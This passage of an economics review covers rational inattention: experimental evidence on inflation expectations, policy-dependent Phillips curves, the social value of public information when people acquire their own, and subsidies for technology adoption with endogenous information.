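In *Tell Me Something I Don't Already Know*, Weber, Candia and colleagues (2025) run randomised trials in which they ask people what inflation they expect, show a random subset a public figure, such as the latest inflation rate or the central bank's target, and then ask everyone again. People who already know the figure have no reason to change their answer, so a small response in these trials is a sign of attention. In Pfäuti's regressions, a large response is the sign of attention.

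In a 2018 American trial, control-group households whose first answer was one point higher gave a second answer that was 0.85 points higher on average. Among households that had seen a figure, the difference was only about 0.2 points, so the figure removed roughly three quarters of the influence of their earlier belief. The table reports this share, which is zero if the figure changes nothing and one if it replaces the earlier belief completely.

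| Group | Low inflation | High inflation |
|---|---|---|
| US households | 0.75 (2018) | 0.25 (late 2021 to early 2022) |
| Italian firms | 0.45 (2012–2021) | 0.04 (2021–2023) |
| US firms | 0.73 (2019) | 0.52 (2023) |
| New Zealand firms | 0.35 to 0.95 (2014–2019) | |
| Uruguayan firms | | about 0 (2018–2023) |

New Zealand's inflation never exceeded 2.5 percent during its trials, while Uruguay's averaged about 8 percent. Pooling all the trials, Weber and colleagues find that each additional percentage point of inflation lowers the displaced share by 0.064. The share is about 0.6 when inflation is near 2 percent and reaches zero at about 11.5 percent.

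Random assignment makes each trial convincing, but inflation rates don't vary at random across countries or years, so Weber and colleagues check whether something else could explain the pattern. People's reported uncertainty about their own forecasts stayed flat or rose slightly, so greater confidence in those forecasts doesn't seem to explain it. Trust in the head of the Federal Reserve was about the same in 2023 as in 2014, so a loss of faith in official figures doesn't seem to explain it either. People did come to see inflation as more persistent, which could explain why they responded less to figures on past inflation, but not why they also responded less to forecasts. The best remaining explanation is that more people already knew the figures. American households seem to have learned much more about recent inflation than about the Federal Reserve's target, since their response to the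 target changed less.

### What surveys cannot show about firms' attention costs

People may follow inflation more closely because it matters more to them or because the news covers it more. Pfäuti favours the first explanation. More news coverage would make information easier to get, which should leave people less uncertain, but the trials show no fall in uncertainty.

Weber and colleagues think the evidence cannot settle this, because the trials would show the same thing whether the official inflation rate became easier to look up or inflation became more volatile. In their model, people can estimate inflation from the prices they see, which takes effort in proportion to the information they process, or look up the official rate, which takes a fixed amount of effort. They look it up more often in both cases. If looking it up becomes easier, they spend less effort on their own estimates,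 and their uncertainty and total attention stay the same. If inflation becomes more volatile, their total attention rises.

The attention rule assumes that the effort needed to follow inflation stays fixed, but a central bank that calms inflation may also reduce news coverage of it and so make information harder to find. An economist who attributed the whole fall in attention to lower stakes would then misjudge how firms would respond to the next policy change.

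The evidence is thinnest for firms, whose attention matters most for price setting. Pfäuti's estimate that their response weight rose from almost zero to 0.48 uses only 23 quarterly observations. The American trials covered about 300 firms each, too few to show that the fall from 0.73 to 0.52 was more than chance. The Italian evidence is stronger, but even a precise response weight would identify only R, which combines the cost of attention with the stakes and the firm's uncertainty. Two firms can have the same R even if one has higher stakes and higher costs, and so spends more on attention.

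These surveys also ask about consumer prices, but a firm's best price depends on its own costs and customers. The surveys therefore cannot show whether the first small amount of attention to a markup shock has a non-negligible cost, which is a necessary condition for complete price stabilisation.

### A Phillips curve that depends on policy

The Phillips curve describes how inflation rises with economic activity. In many models its slope depends on how often firms can change their prices, and economists usually hold that frequency fixed when they compare policies. If firms choose how attentive to be, the slope also depends on monetary policy.

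Suppose total spending unexpectedly rises by q percent, and a fully informed firm would raise its price by the same percentage. If firms' response weight is θ, prices rise by θq percent and output rises by (1 − θ)q percent. The slope is the percentage increase in prices for each one percent increase in output, which is θ/(1 − θ). Under the attention rule, θ is 1 − 1/R, so the slope is R − 1.

When R is 5, prices absorb 80 percent of a change in spending and the slope is 4. The table shows what happens if the central bank then halves the standard deviation of spending. All standard deviations are relative to the original standard deviation of spending.

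| | Slope | Volatility of prices | Volatility of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| After, if a fixed 80% of firms can change prices | 4 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| After, if the noise in firms' signals is fixed | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After, if firms choose their attention | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

With a fixed share of flexible prices, calmer spending halves the volatility of both prices and output. But when firms choose how much attention to pay, R falls to 1.25 and they miss most of the remaining changes in spending. Prices become very stable, while output becomes twice as volatile. If the bank calms spending further, output volatility rises to 0.45 before it starts to fall, and it drops below its original level only after the bank has removed more than 80 percent of spending volatility.

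The policy may still be worthwhile, because firms' prices also differ less from one another. Under the objective from the previous section, which puts a weight of 5.83 on price dispersion, the loss falls from 0.97 to 0.39.

*Dynamic Rational Inattention and the Phillips Curve* (Afrouzi and Yang, 2021) develops this mechanism in a dynamic model. When the central bank reacts more strongly to inflation, firms have less reason to track the changes that would affect their prices, so they pay less attention and the Phillips curve becomes flatter. *Business Cycle Dynamics under Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak and Wiederholt, 2015) studies changes to the monetary policy rule in a full model of the economy where both households and firms are inattentive. The effects differ greatly from those in the models central banks commonly use, because households and firms shift their attention when policy changes.

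Inattention can flatten the Phillips curve even if prices are sticky for other reasons. In Pfäuti's model of the inflation target, inflation depends on expected inflation and on the output gap, the percentage difference between output and its efficient level. When a boom raises inflation, attentive firms raise their expectations, which pushes inflation up further. The slope of the curve is κ/(1 − βγ), where κ is the effect of the output gap when expectations stay fixed, β is the weight that firms give to the future, and γ is the level of attention. With Pfäuti's values of 0.057 for κ and 0.9975 for β, the slope is 0.23 when γ is 0.75 but only 0.06 when γ is 0.05.

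A central bank that mistakes this flatness for a permanent feature of the economy will underestimate how much a boom raises inflation. It would expect output 2 percent above its efficient level to add 0.12 percentage points to quarterly inflation, but the increase would be 0.45 points if the boom raised attention back to 0.75.

### The inflation target under low attention

Low attention makes inflation easier to control in normal times. When a shock raises prices, people barely change their expectations, so inflation rises less. In Pfäuti's model, lower attention therefore improves welfare as long as the central bank can always cut interest rates.

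But interest rates cannot fall far below zero, because people would hold cash instead. Once the bank reaches this lower bound, it can still reduce the real interest rate (the interest rate minus expected inflation) by raising expected inflation. It might promise to keep policy loose after the economy recovers. An inattentive public adjusts its expectations only slowly, so the promise has less effect. In Pfäuti's model, a promise of a given real rate in the next quarter raises current inflation less than one-fourth as much when γ is 0.05 as when it is 0.75. When the public is inattentive, the shock that forced rates down also has a smaller initial effect on inflation, but expectations then take longer to recover.

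Pfäuti calls the result an inflation-attention trap. In one simulation, the central bank follows a standard interest rate rule and a severe fall in demand pushes rates to zero. If people have full information, rates rise above zero after six quarters. If γ is 0.3, they take twice as long, and inflation is still well below normal five years after the shock.

A higher inflation target reduces this danger. The model assumes an average real interest rate of 1 percent, so with zero inflation the average nominal rate is also 1 percent and the bank has little room to cut. With 2 percent inflation, it can cut by three points. For response weights of 0.05 and 0.1, close to the estimates for the 2010s, Pfäuti finds that the best target is two to three points higher than it would be under full information and rational expectations. Higher inflation itself reduces welfare, and this loss outweighs the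 gain from steadier expectations, so lower attention reduces welfare once the model includes the lower bound.

Allowing rates to fall to −0.5 percent lowers the best target somewhat, though by less when attention is low. Pfäuti also assumes that people expect inflation to stay at its current rate on average, but this assumption does not explain the result. When people have this belief but pay full attention, the best target is almost the same as under rational expectations.

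The more important assumption is that attention within an economy stays fixed when the target changes. Pfäuti varies attention only across economies. In this report's terms, the recommended target is therefore the best policy under given information. The assumption is partly defensible, because steady inflation needs little attention whatever its rate, and inflation in the model is least volatile when attention is low. But the later threshold estimates suggest that people start to watch inflation when it reaches about 4 percent. If the best target under rational expectations were zero, the recommended target would be 2 to 3 percent, only one or two points below the level at which attention doubles.

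### Policy when attention depends on inflation

The threshold makes inflation surges more likely than deflation, because attention rises when inflation is high but not when it is very low. In Pfäuti's threshold model, inflation exceeds 8 percent about 8 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent of the time without the threshold. After a surge, people stop paying close attention while their expectations are still high, which slows the return to normal inflation.

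In this model, Pfäuti finds that the central bank's losses are much larger under standard interest rate rules than under strict inflation targeting or the rules that would be best if the public had rational expectations. Those stricter rules keep inflation below the attention threshold almost all the time. A central bank can respond strongly to inflation and still have a higher target, but this model omits the lower bound on interest rates, and the earlier model used to study the target has no attention threshold. Pfäuti leaves the fully optimal policy with an attention threshold to future research, so the best target when both the threshold and the lower bound matter remains unknown.

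This gap affects a wider debate about inflation targets. *Optimal Inflation Rate* (2026), a meta-analysis, finds that the lower bound on interest rates supports a higher target, but that how much higher depends on productivity growth, fiscal policy and how often interest rates hit the bound. It also discusses Laurence Ball's proposal for a 4 percent target. If Pfäuti's threshold is right, such a target would keep inflation close to the point where people start paying more attention, so even small shocks could push the economy into the more volatile regime. Ball's proposal would then have a drawback that is left out when economists weigh only the harm from higher average inflation against the benefit of more room to cut rates.

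Hahn and Marencak (2026) question whether central banks should stabilise overall inflation. They argue for giving particular weight to the prices that shape people's perceptions of inflation. In the euro area, food accounts for about 20 percent of the fluctuations in overall inflation but about 40 percent of the variance of changes in perceived inflation. A central bank that reacts only to the overall rate could miss a rise in food prices that makes households think inflation is much higher than it is.

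## How much a public authority should announce

Monetary policy indirectly changes what people know by changing how much they gain from learning. A public authority can also inform people directly, by publishing statistics, forecasts or its own plans. Australia once moved from monthly to quarterly trade figures because noise in the monthly figures seemed to make financial markets too volatile. Morris and Shin (2002) mention this case in *Social Value of Public Information* and offer a model in which publishing less can be the right choice. Their model takes people's own information as given, and its main conclusion changes when people decide how much of it to acquire.

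### Matching the facts and matching each other

Each of many people chooses an action, such as a price or an amount to invest. They want it to be close to the fundamental θ, which nobody observes exactly, and also close to what other people choose. A person's payoff is

−(1 − r)·(action − θ)² − r·(L − average L),

where L is the average squared distance between this person's action and everyone else's. The coordination weight r lies between 0 and 1. The second term makes the model a "beauty contest", after John Maynard Keynes's comparison of investors to newspaper readers who win a prize by picking the faces that other readers pick. One person's gain in this contest is another's loss, so the term cancels out on average. Average utility is therefore −(1 − r) times the mean squared distance between actions and θ, and society as a whole gains nothing from coordination.

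Everyone sees the same public signal, with precision α, and each person also has a private signal, with precision β. The best action is 1 − r times the person's estimate of θ plus r times their estimate of the average action. The public signal is especially useful for the second estimate because everyone else has seen it too. If others put weight μ on their private signals, a person's best weight is (1 − r + rμ)·β/(α + β). In equilibrium this equals μ, which gives

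μ = (1 − r)β/D, where D = α + (1 − r)β.

The public signal gets the remaining weight, α/D. Someone who cared only about θ would give it less, α/(α + β). People thus overreact to public information, though each acts rationally.

The noise in the two signals makes the mean squared distance from θ equal to (α/D)²/α + μ²/β, so average utility is

U = −(1 − r)·(α + (1 − r)²β)/D².

Its derivative with respect to α is (1 − r)·(α − (2r − 1)(1 − r)β)/D³. More public precision therefore lowers average utility exactly when

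α < (2r − 1)(1 − r)β.

This can happen only if r is greater than one half. A more precise announcement contains less noise, but it also draws people further away from their private signals. If those signals are much better than the announcement, the second effect is larger.

Colombo and Femminis (2007), in *The Social Value of Public Information with Costly Information Acquisition*, note that the economist Lars Svensson questioned whether better public information could plausibly do harm in practice. The algebra gives his doubt some support. Because (2r − 1)(1 − r) is never more than one eighth, a small improvement in public information can do harm only if private information is over eight times as precise. But the condition for an announcement to be worse than silence is much less demanding. With no other common information, an announcement is better than silence only if α exceeds (2r −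 1)β. When r is 0.75, an announcement less than half as precise as people's own information is worse than none.

### When people buy their own information

Morris and Shin expected costly learning to make the problem worse, because people who rely less on their own information have less reason to collect it. Colombo and Femminis modeled this case and concluded the opposite. In their model, people see how precise public information will be and then buy precision for their private information at a constant cost c per unit.

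Consider one person who buys slightly more. By the envelope argument, adjusting the weights on the two signals has no first-order effect on this person's payoff, so only the reduction in noise counts. Private noise adds μ²/β to the expected squared distance from θ, which has weight 1 − r, and the same amount to the distance from other people, which has weight r. The weights sum to one, so another unit of precision is worth μ²/β², or (1 − r)²/D². People buy precision until this equals c, which gives

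α + (1 − r)β = (1 − r)/√c.

The right-hand side does not depend on α, so as long as people buy any private information, one more unit of public precision displaces 1/(1 − r) units of private precision. If r is zero, people give up one unit of private precision for each unit of public precision. If they have a stronger desire to coordinate, they give up more than one.

Because D stays constant, the effect on welfare is easy to calculate. Each unit of public precision lowers average utility before costs by cr/(1 − r), because people are less well informed overall, but saves them c/(1 − r) in learning costs. The net gain is c, whatever the value of r. A free unit of public precision is therefore worth as much to each person as a free unit of private precision.

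For example, let r = 0.75, c = 0.0625 and α = 0.2. People then choose β = 3.2, and D = 1. Average utility falls at a rate of 0.05 per unit of public precision if β is fixed, but average utility net of costs rises at a rate of 0.0625 if people choose β. The table shows both versions of this economy as public precision changes, with all utilities net of the cost of private information.

| Public precision | Utility if β stays at 3.2 | β that people choose | Utility if people choose β |
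|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.278 | 4.0 | −0.313 |
| 0.2 | −0.300 | 3.2 | −0.300 |
| 0.4 | −0.304 | 2.4 | −0.288 |
| 0.6 | −0.302 | 1.6 | −0.275 |
| 1.0 | −0.293 | 0 | −0.250 |
| 2.0 | −0.270 | 0 | −0.125 |

An authority that assumed that people's private information was fixed would prefer announcing nothing to making an announcement with a precision below 1.6. But if people choose their information, announcing nothing is the worst policy in the table.

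The favourable result depends on counting learning costs as real losses, as constrained efficiency requires. When public precision rises from 0.2 to 0.4, spending on private information falls from 0.20 to 0.15, but average utility before costs also falls, from −0.100 to −0.138, so a planner who ignored the saving would oppose the announcement.

An authority that wanted only to keep the average action close to θ, an objective that Morris and Shin also consider, would do the same. Unlike private noise, public noise does not cancel out across many people. In the illustration, the variance of the average action around θ doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, whereas it would rise only to 0.28 if β were fixed. A central bank that judged its announcements by the stability of the whole economy could reasonably conclude that they were doing harm, even though they made people better off on average.

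Colombo and Femminis also consider announcements that cost taxpayers money. While people still buy private information, each unit of public precision raises welfare by c minus its cost per person. Once public precision is high enough, people stop learning on their own, and further announcements make everyone better informed. So it can be best for the authority to supply all the information, even if each unit costs somewhat more per person than private information. With the values of r and c above and no other common information, this holds as long as the public cost is below 0.098 per person, about 56 percent more than the private cost. The public cost per person is probably much lower than that in most cases, since one announcement serves everyone.

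### Why people learn too much or too little

Displacement helps in the illustration because people were learning too much. At the starting point, another unit of private precision is worth 0.0625 to the person who acquires it but raises average utility by only 0.034. Three quarters of the private gain comes from doing better in the contest, at other people's expense. The remaining 0.016 comes directly from being closer to θ. Average utility rises by a further 0.019 because better-informed people rely less on the public signal, which partly corrects their overreaction. Each unit that people give up therefore produces a net social gain of 0.028, and an extra unit of public precision displaces four of them. The total gain of 0.1125 outweighs the direct loss of 0.05.

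Colombo and colleagues analyse this kind of inefficiency for a much wider range of payoffs. As the gas network example showed, people can put the right weights on their signals and still collect the wrong amount of information. The right weights depend on how harmful shared mistakes are relative to mistakes that differ from person to person, while the right amount of private learning depends on how harmful the individual mistakes are in absolute terms.

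An important externality comes from the dispersion of people's actions. More precise private signals reduce this dispersion if people keep the same weights on their signals. No single person noticeably affects overall dispersion, so nobody takes this effect into account when deciding how much to learn. When people use their information efficiently, they therefore learn too little if dispersion hurts others and too much if it benefits others.

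In the beauty contest, dispersion benefits others because a person does better when rivals are far apart. But people also overreact to public information, which on its own would make them learn too little. In the illustration, people choose a private precision of 3.2. A planner who controlled only how they learn would choose about 2.4, and one who also controlled how they act would choose 1.8.

Once public information improves beyond α = 0.5 in the illustration, people learn too little, and an announcement does less good because it displaces some of their learning. At α = 0.6, where people choose β = 1.6, an extra unit of public precision would raise average utility by 0.1 if β were fixed, but it raises net utility by only 0.0625 when people adjust. An analyst who treated people's learning as fixed would therefore undervalue announcements when public information is imprecise and overvalue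 them when it is fairly precise.

The direction can differ in other economies. In a model of price setting, Llosa and Venkateswaran (2013) find that public information can displace private information and reduce welfare. They also find that correcting firms' market power can reduce welfare, because it changes the incentive to learn.

### Rising costs of learning

Colombo and Femminis defend their constant unit cost of precision on the grounds that the precisions of independent signals add up. A person who buys two equally good reports therefore gets twice the precision at twice the price. The argument is weaker if the reports share some errors, because the second then adds less than the first. It also fits an investor who buys research better than it fits a shopkeeper with limited time to read.

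*The Social Value of Public Information with Convex Costs of Information Acquisition* (Ui, 2014) shows that free public information raises welfare for every α and r only if the cost of private precision is linear. If each further unit of precision costs more than the last, announcements do harm for some values of α and r. As people cut back on learning, their remaining units become cheaper, so they cut back less and save less than they would if the cost were linear.

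The next table reworks the illustration using Ui's formulas, with costs proportional to β², β³ or β⁴. In each row, people start with α = 0.2, β = 3.2 and a marginal cost of 0.0625, so the rows differ only in how fast the marginal cost rises.

| Cost of private precision | Private precision displaced by one public unit | Change in net utility per public unit |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to β | 4.0 | +0.063 |
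| Proportional to β² | 2.5 | +0.019 |
| Proportional to β³ | 1.8 | 0 |
| Proportional to β⁴ | 1.4 | −0.011 |
| β fixed | 0 | −0.050 |

For costs proportional to β^ρ, Ui finds that announcements can reduce welfare only if r exceeds (ρ + 1)/(2ρ). This threshold is 0.75 for quadratic costs and falls towards one half, the threshold of Morris and Shin, as costs become steeper. The two original results are therefore opposite ends of a range. A real economy's position in that range depends on how quickly the cost of learning rises, which is much harder to observe than how much people know.

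### When people can learn in any form

In all these versions, people pay for the precision of a signal about θ. In *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition* (Ui, 2022), they can choose any kind of signal and pay a fixed cost m per bit, the standard assumption of rational inattention. Each person wants to match a target, which is 1 − r times θ plus r times the average action. Let γ be the response weight, the share of the target's remaining variance that private attention removes after the announcement. For the beauty contest, Ui's equilibrium implies that people's uncertainty about θ after both kinds of information is

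(m/(2·ln 2))·((1 − rγ)/(1 − r))².

If r is zero, this is a constant. Each bit the authority supplies replaces one bit of private attention, much as the household in the gas example offset lower stakes by learning less. If r is positive, an announcement that lowers γ leaves people more uncertain about θ. Ui proves that more public information reduces total information exactly when actions are complements, as long as people still acquire private information and the equilibrium is unique. If actions are substitutes, so that people want to differ, total information rises.

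The same thing happens when people buy precision at a constant unit cost, so an authority cannot assume that announcing more will leave people better informed. In the illustration, a unit of public precision displaces four private units, so total precision falls by three units.

Flexible learning also lowers the value of r above which more public information can reduce welfare. In the beauty contest, this threshold is about 0.38, compared with 0.5 when private information is fixed. Morris and Shin find the harm when public information is vague. With a fixed cost per bit, however, improving vague public information always helps because it saves people a lot of costly private learning. More public information does harm only when it is already almost good enough for people to stop learning, because there is little cost left to save.

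With a cost per bit, this harmful range is narrow. For r = 0.5, Ui's formulas place it in the last 4 percent before the precision at which people stop learning. Ui also considers a cost based on Fisher information, another measure of how informative a signal is, which does not grow without limit as people learn more. With this cost and r above 0.38, announcements reduce welfare at every level of public precision low enough that people are certain to learn on their own. Full disclosure is still best in the beauty contest under either cost function, because people who know θ exactly make no mistakes and have nothing left to learn. But an authority that has only a rough forecast cannot offer full disclosure.

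### Evidence on displacement

Middeldorp and Rosenkranz, in *Central bank transparency and the crowding out of private information*, tested whether public information displaces private learning in a laboratory asset market. They based the experiment on a theoretical model and chose its parameters using real-world measurements. Public information did displace private learning, but the market became worse at predicting only where the displacement was strongest. The experiment therefore supports the idea of displacement more than the fear that transparency will leave markets badly informed.

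The theory behind that fear comes from *Central Bank Transparency and the Crowding Out of Private Information* (Kool, Middeldorp and Rosenkranz, 2011). In its model of a financial market, displacement can make traders less able to predict monetary policy, so a central bank with information of intermediate precision should disclose less than it knows. However, *Central Bank Transparency, the Accuracy of Professional Forecasts, and Interest Rate Volatility* (Middeldorp, 2011) uses data from 24 economies and finds that greater transparency is associated with more accurate forecasts of interest rates three months ahead and with less volatile rates. Displacement could still be occurring, since forecasts can improve even while forecasters do less research of their own. The study also does not measure what forecasters spend on research, which is where Colombo and Femminis find the benefit.

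Reading an announcement takes attention too. *Double overreaction in beauty contests with information acquisition* (Baeriswyl, Boun My and Cornand, 2020) lets people choose how much attention to give public disclosures. In theory, a stronger desire to coordinate makes people attend more closely to the disclosures, and this extra attention makes them give the disclosures more weight. In the laboratory, both effects appeared but were weaker than predicted. If coordination matters less to real people than the models assume, both the overreaction in Morris and Shin and the more than one-for-one displacement in Colombo and Femminis are probably too large.

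Public information can even encourage private learning, instead of displacing it, when people choose between two options. A little information always changes an action that people can adjust finely, such as a price, but it may not change a yes-or-no decision, so people who already lean one way may see no point in learning a little more. Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues (2023), in *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?*, show that the promise of further free information can restore the incentive, because a small private signal combined with it might change the decision.

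Their experiment asked students to guess whether a jar was red or blue. Sixty of its 100 balls matched the jar's colour. Each student saw four balls for free and could buy up to five more draws, and the experimenters varied how many of the free balls they showed before the student decided how many to buy. Suppose a student has seen all four free balls, three red and one blue. Buying only one or two more draws is pointless, because they cannot make blue the better guess. A student who has seen two red balls and expects two more free ones has the same beliefs, but even one extra draw could be decisive.

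In two rounds of sessions, with 72 and 84 students, those who leaned towards one colour bought more information when more free balls were still to come. Those with evenly balanced evidence bought less, as the usual displacement argument predicts. The experiment had no coordination motive, so it does not test the beauty contest, but it suggests that timing matters for decisions such as whether to enter a market. A firm that leans against entry may do no research of its own after reading an official forecast, but might do some if it knew another forecast was due before it had to decide.

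## Subsidies for investments that benefit other firms

A firm that adopts a new technology can make it more useful to other firms, for example because the firm's experience leads to better software and support. The firm gains nothing from this benefit, so governments often pay firms to adopt. The payment can be a fixed sum or depend on how profitable the technology turns out to be. *Investment Subsidies with Spillovers and Endogenous Private Information* (Colombo, Femminis and Pavan, 2025; published in the *Journal of Economic Theory*, 2026) shows that a fixed sum is enough when firms' information is given, but not when firms have to acquire it.

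### The adoption decision

In the model, many firms each produce their own variety of an intermediate good, and retailers combine the varieties into a final good. Before producing, each firm decides whether to adopt a new technology, such as one based on AI, at a cost k. With l units of labour, its output is

(1 + Θ·(1 + βN))·l^ψ if it adopts, and l^ψ if it does not.

N is the share of firms that adopt, β is the strength of the spillover between them, and Θ stands for economic conditions that affect the technology's profitability. Adoption always raises output, but the increase may not justify the cost.

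Firms do not know Θ when they decide whether to adopt. Each firm first chooses how precise its private signal of log Θ will be, at a cost that rises with precision, and then receives the signal. After the adoption decisions, Θ and N become public, and firms set prices and hire workers. The government announces its payments before all of this. It can see which firms adopted, but it cannot verify how much they learned or whether they used it, so it cannot pay for research directly.

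Firms' market power and the spillover keep the market from reaching constrained efficiency. A subsidy proportional to revenue can offset market power. Its rate is 1/(v − 1), where v is the elasticity of substitution between varieties, or 25 percent when v is five. In Angeletos and La'O's economy, which has no spillovers, this subsidy and a suitable monetary policy also give firms the right incentive to learn. Here the government must also pay adopters because of the spillover.

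The formula for the externality looks complicated but has a simple meaning. One more adoption raises the value of final output, through its effect on other firms, by

[ΘβN/(1 + Θ(1 + βN))] × (revenue of an adopting firm).

The fraction is the share of an adopter's productivity that comes from other firms' adoption. If Θ and β are both 1 and half of all firms adopt, productivity is 2.5, of which 0.5 comes from the spillover, so the externality is 20 percent of an adopter's revenue. If Θ is 0.5 and only a fifth of firms adopt, it is about 6 percent. The externality is larger in good states because the technology works better and more adopters benefit.

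### A constant subsidy under given information

Suppose first that the precision of firms' signals is fixed. Because adoption is a yes-or-no decision, a subsidy only has to make each firm's expected profit from adopting positive when adoption is socially worthwhile and negative when it is not. The size of that profit does not have to be correct.

If the social value of adoption rises with both Θ and N, the planner wants firms to adopt when their signal exceeds some threshold. Colombo and colleagues show that the government can achieve this, without ever learning Θ, by paying every adopter a subsidy equal to the externality that a firm exactly at the threshold expects to create. That firm is then indifferent between adopting and staying out. Firms with better signals expect higher profits and adopt, while firms with worse signals stay out.

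This result requires v to be less than 1 + (1 + ε)/(εψ), where 1/ε is the percentage by which labour supply rises when wages rise by one percent. With v equal to five and constant returns to labour (ψ = 1), labour supply would have to rise by more than three percent for a one percent rise in wages. This demanding condition limits the case for a constant subsidy even under given information.

This example has two equally likely states, good and bad, and leaves out prices and wages. Adoption gives the firm a return of 1 in the good state and −3 in the bad state. Other firms gain 2 in the good state and nothing in the bad state. The social return is therefore 3 or −3, so a firm should adopt whenever it thinks the good state is more likely than not. Without a subsidy, it would adopt only if it thought the good state was at least 75 percent likely.

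A constant subsidy of 1 raises the firm's returns to 2 in the good state and −2 in the bad state. Whatever signal it has received, the firm now adopts exactly when it considers the good state more likely. The marginal firm considers the two states equally likely, so the subsidy equals the externality it expects, ½·2 + ½·0 = 1.

### The gain from accuracy

Now let firms choose how much to learn. Each receives a signal that is right with probability q and pays a learning cost of 5(q − ½)². A firm that follows its signal adopts with probability q in the good state and 1 − q in the bad state. Before learning costs, its expected profit under the constant subsidy is

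½·q·2 − ½·(1 − q)·2 = 2q − 1,

so accuracy is worth 2 per unit of q. The same calculation with the social returns gives 3q − 1.5, so accuracy is worth 3 to society. The marginal cost of accuracy is 10(q − ½). Firms therefore choose q = 0.7, while the planner wants q = 0.8.

The gain from accuracy depends on the gap between the returns in the two states. A constant payment raises both returns by the same amount, so the gap for firms stays at 4, whereas the social gap is 6. Firms therefore collect too little information, although they use what they collect correctly. Raising the payment would not help, because it would leave the gap unchanged and might lead firms to adopt regardless of their signal.

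If the government instead pays adopters 2 in the good state and nothing in the bad state, firms' returns are 3 and −3, the same as the social returns. Firms then choose q = 0.8. The table compares this subsidy with other payments. Welfare is net of learning costs, and all amounts are averages per firm.

| Payment in bad state | Payment in good state | Accuracy chosen | Welfare | Government spending |
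|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 (no learning) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| −1 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 1.30 |

Every policy in the table except the first leads firms to the right adoption decision for any signal, so if firms' information is given, these policies differ only in cost. If firms acquire their own information, the policies have very different effects. The worst of the four pays adopters only when the technology performs poorly, much as a loan guarantee would. It encourages adoption but protects firms from the consequences of a bad decision, so they put less effort into finding out whether they should adopt. The best policy pays most when adopters are already doing well, which may be hard to defend in public.

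The whole benefit of the reform comes from firms learning more, so an analyst who measured an accuracy of 0.7 under the constant subsidy and treated it as fixed would see no reason for reform. At that accuracy, paying 2 in the good state leads to the same adoption decisions and the same welfare of 0.40, but costs the government 0.70 per firm instead of 0.50.

### The general condition

An earlier version of the paper, Colombo, Femminis and Pavan (2023), in *Subsidies to Technology Adoption when Firms' Information is Endogenous*, separates the two tasks of the subsidy. For the marginal firm, the expected subsidy has to equal the expected externality. The subsidy also has to vary with the state in a particular way. Let s(Θ) be the subsidy, e(Θ) the externality, and ΔN(Θ) the change in the share of adopters when all firms' signals become slightly more precise but their adoption threshold stays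 the same. The second requirement is

E[s(Θ)·ΔN(Θ)] = E[e(Θ)·ΔN(Θ)].

More precise information makes firms adopt more often in good states and less often in bad ones, so ΔN is positive when Θ is high and negative when it is low. The left side is the gain from precision that a firm receives through the subsidy, and the right side is the gain that other firms receive through the spillover. When the two sides are equal, a firm gains as much from learning as society does.

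In the illustration, ΔN is 1 in the good state and −1 in the bad state, so the condition requires the payment in the good state to exceed the payment in the bad state by 2. For the marginal firm to decide correctly, the two payments must also add up to 2. Only a payment of 2 in the good state and 0 in the bad state satisfies both conditions.

A constant subsidy can cause too little learning, too much, or the right amount, depending on how the externality differs between states. If the externality in the illustration were 1 in both states, a constant subsidy of 1 would be right. If it were 2 in the bad state and 0 in the good state, the same subsidy would cause too much learning, since firms would still choose 0.7 but the planner would want only 0.6. In Colombo and colleagues' model, a constant subsidy causes too little learning because the spillover is stronger when the technology is more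 profitable.

A subsidy equal to the externality in every state satisfies the general condition because s then equals e. Colombo and colleagues call it a Pigouvian correction, after the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed in 1920 that governments tax or subsidise activities by the amount of their effect on others. Economists already knew that such a correction works when everyone has full information and the government can verify what firms do. The new result is that it also works when the government can verify neither what firms learn nor how they use it. Once profit equals social value in every state, a firm that maximises its expected profit will choose the efficient precision without supervision. This argument holds without the restriction on v, so the more complicated subsidy works in more economies than the constant one.

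However, it establishes only that efficient behaviour is an equilibrium, meaning that each firm behaves efficiently if it expects the others to do so. Because adoption is more profitable when others adopt, pessimistic firms might all still choose not to adopt, and the subsidy would then have to be large enough to rule this out. The central bank in Paciello and Wiederholt's model faced a similar difficulty and had to tighten more to exclude unwanted equilibria.

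### When the government does not know what learning costs

The externality in each state depends on how many firms adopt, which depends on how much they learn. To announce in advance what it will pay in each state, the government therefore has to predict how much firms will learn, which requires knowing their learning costs. It is unlikely to have good information about these.

Colombo and colleagues solve this problem by tying the subsidy to what firms do. The government promises to wait until firms have made their adoption and employment decisions, calculate the externality from those decisions, and pay adopters that amount, so it does not have to predict anything. Firms know their own learning costs and work out how much learning is worthwhile. The result holds for any kind of signal and when firms differ in their costs of learning or adoption. If firms choose how much to invest instead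 of just whether to adopt, the government pays the same rate on each unit of investment.

In the illustration, suppose that each adoption in the good state is worth 2.5·N to other firms, whether or not they have adopted, where N is the share of firms that adopt. At an accuracy of 0.8, N is 0.8 in the good state and the externality is 2, as before. The government believes that the learning cost is 5(q − ½)² and promises to pay 2 in the good state, but the true cost is 4(q − ½)². Firms then choose an accuracy of 0.875. The planner would want 0.889, because each adoption is worth more to other firms when firms are more accurate. Firms choose 0.889 if the government instead promises to pay 2.5 times the actual share of firms that adopt. The error from the fixed payment is small here, but it would be larger if the externality rose more steeply with adoption.

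### Why Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments fail

Economists already had a general method for making people learn the right amount, called Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments. These make each participant's payoff rise and fall with total welfare, so participants want to collect information whenever it is worth its cost to society. Bergemann and Välimäki (2002) prove in *Information Acquisition and Efficient Mechanism Design* that the payments lead to both efficient learning and efficient decisions when what one participant knows does not affect the value of the outcome to others.

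The adoption model has a continuum of firms, each infinitely small. A single firm's decision does not change total welfare, so a payment based on the firm's contribution to the total is zero whether or not it adopts. Such a payment gives the firm no reason to learn for society's benefit. The Pigouvian subsidy avoids this problem by using a rate of change, which is the rise in output from a slight rise in the share of adopters, divided by the rise in the share. This ratio does not shrink to zero as the two changes become smaller.

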